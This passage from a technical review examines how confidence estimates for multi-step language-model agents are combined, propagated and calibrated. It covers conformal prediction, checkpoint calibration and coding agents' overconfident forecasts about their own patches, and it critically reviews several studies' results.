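Now suppose the second stage reports 0.7 for every question. It is still calibrated, but the product is 0.63 on easy questions, where the true value is 0.81, and 0.35 on hard ones, where it is 0.25. Multiplying confidences is therefore more reliable when each stage lowers its confidence on hard questions. The hard-easy effect in language models suggests that they will often lower it too little.

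Multiplication also magnifies any miscalibration of the stages. If 20 independent steps each report 98% confidence and succeed 95% of the time, the product is 67% and the true rate is 36%. Each step is overconfident by three points and the chain by 31. To separate this error from the effect of dependence, Lin and colleagues split the total error in two:

(product of confidences − R) = (product of confidences − product of success rates) − (R − product of success rates).

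The first term on the right measures the gap between the product of the reported confidences and the product of the success rates. The second measures dependence between the outcomes. Overconfident steps make the product of the confidences too high, while positive dependence tends to make it too low, so the two errors can partly cancel.

### Four questions in a row

Lin and colleagues measured both terms with chains of four unrelated questions, which were school mathematics problems from GSM8K or trivia questions from TriviaQA. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered the four questions in one shared context or in separate contexts, with 150 chains for each combination of question type and context setup. A chain succeeded if all four answers were right.

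| Questions and context | Accuracy per question | Accuracy to the fourth power | Chains that succeeded | ECE of multiplied confidence | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared | 78.2% | 37% | 42.0% | 0.42 | 0.089 |
| GSM8K, separate | 79.2% | 39% | 38.0% | 0.53 | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA, shared | 74.0% | 30% | 29.3% | 0.36 | 0.001 |
| TriviaQA, separate | 73.0% | 28% | 28.7% | 0.47 | 0.019 |

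Multiplying the accuracies came within about two points of the actual success rate in three of the four conditions. Multiplying the stated confidences gave very poor estimates because the model was overconfident on individual questions, with an average confidence between 90% and 98%. For the mathematics chains in a shared context, the multiplied confidence averaged 84%, twice the success rate of 42%. Overconfidence raised the estimate by 46.8 points, and dependence offset only 4.8 points.

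The shared mathematics chains were also the only ones with a measurable correlation. Its 95% interval runs from 0.023 to 0.159, but this is weak evidence because it is one result from four conditions, with no correction for multiple tests. The experiment shows that overconfidence alone can make a multiplied confidence badly wrong. But no question depends on an earlier answer, so the experiment excludes most of the ways real stages affect each other and can't measure how strongly errors are linked when one stage uses another's output.

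### Dependence in a simulated household

Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. Each action changes what the agent can see and do next. A planner built into the simulation calculates the shortest way to finish the chore from any position, so the researchers could label every step automatically. They ran Qwen3.5-9B for 512 episodes and Llama-3.1-8B for 416, with most of the 134 games played several times.

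The repeated attempts help separate two sources of dependence. If some games are simply harder, successes will cluster in the easy ones even when no error causes another. Comparing attempts at the same game removes this effect. The correlation that remains, between success at one step and unbroken success before it, depended heavily on the definition of a correct step:

| A step is correct if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
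|---|---|---|
| It doesn't lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| The simulation allows the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| It shortens the remaining plan | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The first definition is so lenient that about 96% of steps meet it, which leaves few failures to correlate. Under the two stricter definitions, the steps are clearly dependent in both models. A correlation between steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to label them.

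Even under the lenient definition, the effect accumulated. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average step accuracies gave a 49.0% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the actual rate was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the actual rate was 27.4%. Both errors were within the proven limits of 23.3 and 75.7 points, although the second limit is too wide to be very useful. The correlation was 0.035 with the comparison inside each game and 0.079 without it, so shared difficulty probably accounts for much of the gap. These figures describe unbroken runs of correct steps. An agent can make no incorrect steps and still fail by walking around until its time runs out.

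In ALFWorld, the agents' confidence in individual steps was too low. Over the first ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B was 96% accurate, but its stated confidence was 22.5 points lower, near 74%. Multiplying ten such confidence values gives 5%, while multiplying the ten accuracies gives 66%. The running product was much too high for the chained questions and would be much too low here, so a fixed correction learned on one task could make confidence estimates on the other worse.

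### When a later step repairs an earlier one

All these products assume that no later step repairs an earlier failure, so they are wrong when an agent retries. Suppose a search finds the document 80% of the time, and the agent notices every failure and retries once with the same chance of success. Overall, it finds the document 96% of the time. But software that multiplies the confidence of both attempts will report 64% after a retry. Each retry lowers the reported confidence, even though the option to retry makes the system more reliable.

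One way around this, which Lin and colleagues consider, is to label a step successful if the task can still be completed after it. A failed search then counts as a success as long as the agent can recover, and the product of the step labels always matches the outcome of the task. But nobody can observe this label during a run, and estimating it is the same problem as forecasting the final outcome.

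In ALFWorld, agents often recovered from their first step in the wrong direction but rarely went on to succeed. After that step, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in 60% of Qwen3.5-9B's episodes and 63% of Llama-3.1-8B's, yet only 10% and 8% of the episodes with such an error ended in success. The overall success rates imply that about 78% and 71% of the other episodes succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps agents used to undo their errors. That is plausible with a 50-step limit, but agents also make more errors in harder games, so the errors may not have caused the whole difference.

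A Markov chain can represent retries directly. In a method by Tran-Truong and Le that Lin and colleagues review, the run moves between states such as planning or searching until it reaches success or failure. The chance of eventual success from each state is

r = (I − Q)⁻¹ b,

where Q contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, b contains those of moving straight to success, and I is the identity matrix. If a search succeeds 80% of the time, leads to another search 15% of the time and fails for good 5% of the time, then r = 0.80 / (1 − 0.15), or 94%. This is a true probability of success, and it rises with the chance of recovery. But it relies on the third attempt having the same prospects as the first. If the document isn't in the archive at all, every attempt will fail, and the states would have to distinguish such cases for the estimate to hold.

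### Methods that propagate uncertainty

Other methods try to carry uncertainty from one step to the next without multiplying confidences. Lin and colleagues list ten alternatives to the simple product, but these do not necessarily output probabilities. Two of the best known, SAUP and UProp, produce scores that rank runs from less to more uncertain.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, start from the idea that uncertainty matters more at some steps than at others. For each of N steps, they calculate an uncertainty Uᵢ from the average log probability of the tokens in the agent's reasoning and action. They multiply it by a weight Wᵢ and combine the steps as a root mean square:

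U = √((1/N) Σᵢ (WᵢUᵢ)²).

The weights depend on how far the agent's work has moved from the question and how poorly the result of an action matches the action. A small language model estimates both. A hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of observations, then classifies the agent as on track, moderately off track or badly off track. People have to label example steps to train it.

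Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on three sets of questions. The largest gains came on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. With Llama 3 8B, SAUP separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.787. The best single-step method reached 0.599 and an unweighted root mean square reached 0.584, so the gain came from the weights. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the weights did not help. SAUP scored 0.778 and the unweighted version 0.782. The weights seem to help most where the simpler scores are little better than chance.

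The resulting score can't be used as a probability of success. It has no natural upper limit, and doubling every weight would double it without changing any AUROC. Because the score is an average over steps, a 20-step run and a two-step run with the same average weighted uncertainty get the same score, even though the longer run has ten times as many chances to fail. Converting the score to a probability would require recalibrating it on past runs, and Zhao and colleagues tested only how well it ranks runs.

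UProp does without labelled steps. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty about a decision yₜ into two parts:

H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The first part is the entropy, or spread, of the possible decisions at this step once the earlier ones are known. The second part is mutual information, which measures how much the current decision depends on what the agent decided earlier. Calculating it exactly would mean exploring every possible run, so the method takes samples. At each step it draws ten candidate decisions, continues with one of them at random and keeps the rest for comparison. The more the ten candidates at an earlier step differ, the more uncertainty that step passes on. The method repeats the whole run ten times and averages the results, with an adjustment for the number of steps.

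On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for ordinary entropy averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, UProp had 0.628 and entropy had 0.593. SAUP's gains on StrategyQA were much larger, but SAUP had labelled steps to learn from, and the models were different. Leaving out the mutual information lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, so the inherited part of the uncertainty contains useful information. However, with the default settings, each step needs about a hundred generations where the agent itself would need one. An agent that sends emails or deletes files also can't repeat its run ten times to measure uncertainty.

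UProp's score, like SAUP's, is not a probability. It also leaves out tool errors, because Duan and colleagues assume that the agent's decisions fully determine what the environment returns, and they measure only how much those decisions vary. Like agreement among samples, the score therefore misses a retriever that returns outdated rules every time.

A Bayesian network can estimate the probability that a run has failed and the probability that each stage was at fault. Donaldson and colleagues' 2026 method, also covered in the review, does this by connecting observable signals, such as disagreement among samples, to hidden variables for whether the planner, evaluator and generator each worked correctly. The idea is much older than language model agents: in 2006, Jenny Finkel and Christopher Manning treated language-processing pipelines as Bayesian networks and passed samples of each stage's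 possible outputs to the next stage, instead of only the best guess. The probabilities are reliable only if the network's dependencies, which someone has to specify and fit, are accurate.

### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the user chooses an error rate α, such as 10%, and gets a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. The method needs a score for how poorly an answer fits the model's prediction, such as one minus the model's probability for that answer. The developer calculates this score for the right answer in each of n labelled cases and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

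With 99 labelled cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This holds for any model, however badly calibrated, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

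The guarantee holds only on average over cases. Sets with 90% coverage could contain the right answer to every easy question but to only half of a smaller group of hard ones. The guarantee resembles the constant forecast in this respect, although the size of a set carries some information, because an uncertain model usually needs more answers to reach the threshold.

When each stage is calibrated separately, the joint coverage can be lower than the coverage of any single stage. If three stages each cover exactly 90% of cases, their joint coverage can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 72.9%, the product of the three, if the stages are independent. Kotte (2026), which presents *PASC*, a method for pipelines, incorrectly gives the joint coverage as "at most 72.9%". In Kotte's own experiment, three separately calibrated stages had a joint coverage of 86.5%.

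The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the stages. For a total error of 10% and three stages, each stage gets 3.3%. The total then stays within 10% even if the failures never coincide. The correction is conservative because it counts coinciding failures several times. It also requires a lot of data when there are many stages. An agent with 20 steps would need an error rate of 0.5% at each step, and a threshold that strict requires at least 199 labelled cases.

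PASC avoids the division by taking the highest of the stages' scores for each labelled case and calculating one threshold from these maxima. All the stages' scores are below the threshold exactly when the highest one is, so the ordinary guarantee for a single score covers all the stages together, however they depend on each other. Kotte tested PASC on a pipeline that finds names in a sentence, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types. The calibration set had 1,000 sentences from news articles and the test set had 500.

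| Target coverage | Separate thresholds | Bonferroni | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

Kotte presents PASC's 96.4% coverage at a target of 90% as an advantage over Bonferroni, because the average size of the prediction sets was the same. But by the paper's own theorem, coverage with 1,000 calibration sentences should lie between 90% and 90.1%, unless many scores are tied. Ties are a likely explanation for the excess, since PASC had identical coverage at targets of 90% and 95% and chose the same threshold in all five resamplings.

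PASC fell short of its 80% coverage target, possibly because the calibration and test sentences were not exchangeable. In the first stage alone, a threshold set for 90% coverage covered only 86% of the test sentences. When Kotte mixed the two sets and split them again at random 200 times, coverage averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The original test sentences were therefore probably harder than the calibration sentences, which would lower the coverage of all three methods.

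A more serious problem is that "covered" may not mean correct. As Kotte describes them, the scores measure each stage's confidence in its own prediction, and none of them uses the correct label. A sentence would then count as covered when all three stages are sufficiently confident, even if all three are wrong. The 96.4% would be the share of sentences that pass a confidence threshold, not how often the pipeline is right. The same applies to the test on Twitter and Wikipedia text, where PASC and Bonferroni both reached 100% coverage and separate thresholds reached 65% and 59%. Full coverage at a target of 90% could mean that the threshold was too loose to reject anything.

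The mathematics of PASC is sound, and it would apply to the document system if the scores used correct labels. The retriever's score would then measure how poorly the right document ranked, and the reader's score would measure how little probability the reader gave to the right answer. This approach requires labels for every stage and guarantees more than many users need. Developers who care only about the final answer can calibrate on final outcomes without labelling each stage.

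Some systems use a later stage only for certain cases, which changes what the calibration has to cover. In 2021, Adam Fisch and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a cascade in which models that need little compute discard unlikely answers before more compute-intensive models score the rest. A newer system, described in the review by Lin and colleagues, answers directly when the estimated risk is low, searches for documents when it is not, and abstains if the risk is still too high after the search. Its two thresholds have to be calibrated together because the search only receives questions that were too risky to answer directly. If the second threshold were calibrated on all questions, it would be based on an easier set than the one it is applied to.

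## Confidence during and after an agent's run

A developer can ask the agent directly how likely it is to complete the task, instead of combining confidence estimates for many steps. This avoids the product rule, and the answers are easy to check against a record of final outcomes. The developer can ask before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes.

### The same event with different information

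At all three times, the forecast concerns the same event, the success of the task. What changes is the information behind it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity as

Pr(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I),

where I is whatever the forecaster can see. Before the run, that is the task and perhaps the files it involves. During the run it also includes the steps so far, and afterwards the finished work.

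Studies also differ in which agent they ask for a confidence estimate, and when. Lin and colleagues ask the working agent at every step. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ask the agent after it has finished. Kaddour and colleagues use a second agent, built on the same model, to inspect the first agent's work.

If an agent completes 35% of its tasks, calibrated forecasts of success must average 35% before the runs, halfway through and at the end. Individual forecasts should move towards 0 or 100% as evidence comes in, but their average over the same runs can't change. A rising or falling average is therefore a sign of miscalibration that a developer can see without sorting forecasts into bins.

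### Last, mean and minimum

Some agents report only their confidence in each action. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compare three rules for turning the step confidences c₁, …, c_T into one number for the run:

- the last value, c_T
- the mean, (c₁ + … + c_T) / T
- the minimum, on the principle that a run is only as reliable as its most doubtful step

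The rules can give very different results. If an agent reports 95% confidence for nine steps and 40% for one in the middle, the last value is 95%, the mean is 89.5% and the minimum is 40%. The product would be 25%. None of the three rules follows from a formula for the probability of success, so testing is the only way to find out how well they work.

Zhang and colleagues ran 140 episodes each of the household chores in ALFWorld and of WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and select a product that fits a request. These are the results for a plain agent, which completed 63.6% of the chores and 29.3% of the shopping tasks:

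| Rule | ALFWorld ECE | ALFWorld Brier score | ALFWorld AUROC | WebShop ECE | WebShop Brier score | WebShop AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.913 | 0.335 | 0.288 | 0.863 |
| Mean | 0.286 | 0.272 | 0.783 | 0.342 | 0.305 | 0.758 |
| Minimum | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.667 | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.608 |

The minimum had the lowest ECE on both tasks but by far the worst discrimination. It can never exceed the other two values, so using it usually improves an overconfident agent's calibration just by lowering the reported confidence. It also tends to fall as a run gets longer, because each extra step is another chance for a low value.

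The last value's AUROC of 0.913 may be due in large part to how ALFWorld episodes end. An episode stops when the chore is done or after 50 steps, so the last action of a successful run is the one that completes the chore, such as putting the apple in the fridge, while a failed run may end with the agent opening another drawer. An agent that is sure about putting the apple in the fridge and unsure about opening the drawer will separate successes from failures very well without predicting anything. The last value is also hard to use during a live run, because nobody knows yet which step will be the last.

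The agent's confidence became more accurate when it kept its earlier confidence reports in memory, with a written reason for each. On ALFWorld, the ECE of the minimum confidence fell from 0.255 to 0.104 and its AUROC rose from 0.667 to 0.807, although the success rate hardly changed (65.7%). The higher AUROC means that the confidence separated successes from failures better and was not merely lower. An ECE of 0.104 is about as low as can be expected with 140 episodes, since even a perfectly calibrated agent would score close to 0.1 if the episodes filled ten bins evenly.

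### Scoring the forecast at every checkpoint

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to test forecasts made during a run. A checkpoint is a moment at which the agent states its chance of completing the task, such as the end of each step. Each forecast is paired with the run's final outcome. TC-ECE uses the same formula as ECE but counts checkpoints instead of answers. It requires labels only for final outcomes, so a developer can calculate it from ordinary logs that contain the forecasts.

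Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at step 1 and again at step 10 of every run that gets that far. Of 100 runs, 50 finish successfully before step 10, and 20 of the other 50 succeed later. At step 1 the agent is underconfident by 10 points, because 70% of all runs succeed. At step 10 it is overconfident by 20 points, because only 40% of the remaining runs do. Pooling gives 150 forecasts of 60%, and 90 of them (60%) come from successful runs, so TC-ECE is zero despite the errors at both steps.

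Lin and colleagues therefore define a run forecast as calibrated only if it is calibrated at each checkpoint separately, among the runs that reach that checkpoint. TC-ECE cannot test a definition this strict. To come closer to testing it, they also report each step's ECE and signed gap (positive for overconfidence). The signed gap needs fewer cases than ECE, which helps at late steps, where few runs are left.

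Runs still in progress also differ from those that have finished. In Lin and colleagues' question-answering test on HotpotQA, 201 of 300 runs took exactly three steps, and 77% of these succeeded, compared with 13% of the 15 runs that reached the six-step limit. On ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B completed 31.7% of its episodes, but only 11% of its checkpoints came from successful episodes, because failed episodes run longer and so supply more checkpoints. A forecast of 31.7% would be right on average at the first step but far too high later.

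Lin and colleagues tested four models, two on each task:

| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | 0.248 | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | +30 points | +83 points |

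On ALFWorld, the early gap covers the first ten steps and the late gap covers the last ten before the 50-step limit. All four models were overconfident late in their runs, whether they had been overconfident or underconfident early on, most likely because their forecasts did not fall enough as the runs went on. Llama must have given itself at least an 83% chance of success, on average, over the last ten steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions but worse calibrated, although its late gap comes from only 13 checkpoints and has an interval from 33 to 84 points.

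Recalibrating on pooled checkpoints did not remove the late errors. For Qwen2.5-32B, using one isotonic map for all steps lowered TC-ECE from 0.125 to a nearly perfect 0.028, but the late gaps hardly changed. The largest gap, 32 points, was at step 6. Excluding steps with fewer than 30 checkpoints, a common precaution against noise, would have removed step 6 from the results.

### Comparison with a step counter

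Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression baseline that uses only the number of steps so far. On ALFWorld, its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 0.768 for Llama's, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the agents' own forecasts. The forecasts were also worse on TC-ECE and the Brier score, and all these differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

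An AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance. Llama tended to give higher forecasts at checkpoints of runs that later failed, so a user who relied on them would have done worse than one who ignored them. Isotonic regression can't reverse an order, so it could only flatten Llama's forecasts to almost a constant. The flattened forecasts had a TC-ECE below 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.098, the same Brier score as a constant forecast of 11%. They would have ranked first on TC-ECE alone, despite being useless.

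On HotpotQA, the step counter did much worse because most runs were about the same length. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counter's AUROC was 0.495. Gemini's own forecasts ranked the runs better but were far worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE more than 0.2 higher. With Qwen2.5-32B, the stated forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the counter and were less well calibrated, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether an agent's forecast adds anything to the step number therefore has to be checked for each task and model.

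The baseline must use only information a monitor would have at that point in the run. When Lin and colleagues added the run's final length, the baseline's AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.562 to 0.645. But the final length is unknown during a run, and it partly reveals the outcome, as the last step's confidence probably does in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Confidence in single steps can also be wrong in the opposite direction from the forecast for the run. In the last ten steps on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its actions was 31 points too low, while its forecast of success was 42 points too high. A developer who calibrated one of these numbers would learn nothing about the other. Qwen's confidence averaged 86% at the first step in the wrong direction, higher than its average over the first ten steps, so low step confidence did not mark the first mistake.

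### Coding agents judging their own patches

Kaddour and colleagues studied longer, more realistic tasks. They drew 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and hidden tests checked whether each patch, or proposed code change, was correct. For each attempt, other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success.

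The first of these agents saw only the task and the repository, before any work had begun. A reviewer saw the finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. A second reviewer saw the same patch but was told to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate.

| Model (success rate) | Forecast | Average | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
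| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, finding bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, finding bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, finding bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Every average forecast is far too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%. Always forecasting each model's success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, all better than any score in the table.

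For all three models, the forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, even though a reviewer can see the patch and everything the first agent saw. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the solution depended on the exact name of a Chromium browser setting. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

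With 100 tasks, however, the differences could easily be due to chance. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. The results are much stronger evidence of overconfidence than of any ranking among the methods. The reviewers also had read-only access, so they couldn't see test results. Reviewers that can run the code might do considerably better.

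A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches were correct more often, so part of its apparent preference may have been justified. All the ratings were too high, including those each model gave the other's patches.

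### Doubts that carry no information

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts when a quarter, half and three quarters of each run's steps were complete.

| Model (success rate) | Average at 25% | Average at 50% | Average at 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
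| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Every run contributes to all three checkpoints, so calibrated forecasts would have had the same average at each one. Instead, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's confidence dropped a little more when the patch was correct, by 46 points compared with 38. Across all its runs, Claude's average confidence went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low.

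GPT's ECE was 0.19 at the 75% checkpoint, and Claude's was 0.19 at the 50% checkpoint. Both were lower than with the bug-finding prompt, which Kaddour and colleagues conclude gave the best calibration. Each model's average confidence was falling and happened to be close to its true success rate at that point, but the AUROCs were barely above chance. These checkpoints also can't be identified during a live run, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the run will take.

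### A lower number or a better one

The bug-finding prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It might have lowered every forecast by the same amount, which helps any overconfident agent, or it might have lowered the forecasts for bad patches more than those for good ones, which would mean that the reviewer had found real bugs.

To tell these apart, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in confidence between correct and incorrect patches:

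| Model | Drop for correct patches | Drop for incorrect patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered the forecasts. For the other two models, it seems to have added some information, and AUROC rose as well, but neither difference is statistically significant. At least some of the bugs found were real. One failed patch to the OpenLibrary website added a new identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch 25%. The bug-finding reviews took almost twice as many steps as the ordinary ones and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

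As further evidence that the bug-finding prompt only shifted GPT's forecasts, Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews lowered ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. They mention no held-out tasks or cross-validation, so they probably fitted the curve to the same 100 tasks on which they scored it. Such a fit gets a low ECE almost automatically, because Platt scaling makes the average forecast equal the success rate on those tasks, and when the original forecasts discriminate as poorly as these did, the scaled ones all lie close to that average.

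An ECE as low as 0.01 is unlikely on new tasks. Even a constant forecast of the true success rate would typically have an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks, and that rate would have to be estimated from the old ones. It is therefore more realistic to expect 0.05 or somewhat more. That is still far below 0.30, so the conclusion about GPT probably holds for similar tasks. However, the comparison is not quite fair to the prompt, because the prompt needs no labelled cases.

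The same distinction explains the results Kaddour and colleagues got when they combined the forecast made before the work with the ordinary review. Taking the lower of the two estimates reduced ECE to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, but AUROC was only 0.57 and 0.54. Taking the higher gave the best AUROCs in the study for these models, 0.68 and 0.65, but the worst ECEs, 0.44 and 0.46. Averaging them gave an ECE of 0.37 for GPT and 0.36 for Claude. For Gemini, no combination had an AUROC above 0.53. Kaddour and colleagues observe that the more cautious of two conflicting estimates is usually correct, but when at most a third of attempts succeed, a cautious estimate is usually correct whatever its source. A developer with labelled runs might do better to take the higher estimate for its ranking and then recalibrate it.

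Agreement between the three models did not make their forecasts reliable either. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the models agreed before the work on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Nearly all of them must have been predictions of success, because Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, and Gemini solved only 22 of the tasks. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

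### Changes across model generations

Rabanser and colleagues compared 14 models (15 in the final version of the study) from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. The agents worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times and rated their confidence after each attempt.

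Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, adds that on one of the two benchmarks, most models' confidence scores separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

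Rising accuracy could explain some of the better calibration, as it could on Humanity's Last Exam. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but ECE is not. The discrimination results are harder to explain this way, and they matter more to a user who has to decide which runs to check.

The printed formula for discrimination counts a tie in confidence between a success and a failure as zero, whereas the usual AUROC counts it as half. If the software follows the printed formula, agents that often report the same few round confidence values will look worse at discrimination than they are. The τ-bench sample is also very small. Its 130 runs cover only 26 tasks, and with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, they carry about as much information as 43 independent runs.

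The 26 tasks are those left from an original 50 after other researchers found errors in 24. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration was clearly better on the corrected set than on the full one, as one would expect after removing wrong labels.

The newest models in both studies are now about a year old. Among later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also overconfident in the tests by Lin and colleagues, as was ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in its forecasts for the mathematical conjectures. But in Sánchez's audit, Fable 5's most confident answers were almost perfectly calibrated when the archive contained only relevant documents. None of these later tests involved repairing software, so they don't show how a current coding agent would judge its own patches.

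### When to step in

Suppose a monitor could forecast failure perfectly well calibrated at every step. It still would not know when to interrupt the agent, because a high risk of failure doesn't mean that an interruption would help. Lin and colleagues describe the missing quantity, which they take from another recent paper, as the intervention advantage:

A(h) = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h].

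Here h is the history of the run so far and U is the value of the result, including the loss from intervening. An intervention could be asking the user a question, handing over to a person, making a new plan or stopping the run.

A threshold on risk would treat two runs with a 60% risk of failure alike, even if asking the user a question is worthwhile in only one of them. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1, the advantage of asking depends on how much an answer would raise the chance of success. In the first run, the instructions are unclear and an answer would raise the chance from 40% to 90%, so the advantage of asking is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.4. The second run has almost used up its steps, and an answer would raise the chance only to 45%, so the advantage is −0.05.

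An agent can need help even when the risk of a mistake is low. Suppose that success is worth 1, and that there is a 5% chance that the next command will delete the wrong files, at a loss of 10. Continuing is then worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average. If asking first always prevents the mistake but reduces the value of success by 0.1, it is worth 0.9.

In simpler settings, a threshold is enough. C. K. Chow showed in 1970 that if a system can only answer or abstain, with a fixed loss of λ for abstaining and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, it should answer whenever its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. A fixed threshold is no longer enough when the alternative to answering is to ask a person who may also be wrong. The system should then hand over only the cases in which the person's expected loss, plus the loss from asking, is lower than its own expected loss.

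An intervention during a run can do little after an irreversible action or when no steps are left. On ALFWorld, only 3% of Qwen3.5-9B's episodes and 6% of Llama's succeeded when the first wrong step came early. Because the agent is overconfident late in the run, a monitor that intervenes only when the agent's forecast falls may not act until the step limit.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an agent reconsidered any action in which its confidence fell below a threshold. It generated three alternatives and chose among them by confidence and agreement. Together with a memory of the agent's earlier doubts, this raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 63.6% to 74.3%. Of the 140 chores, the agent completed about 20 that the plain agent failed, and failed about five that the plain agent completed. In one of these failures, the agent had correctly found a pen, but then questioned whether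 it was a pencil, searched a drawer and ran out of steps.

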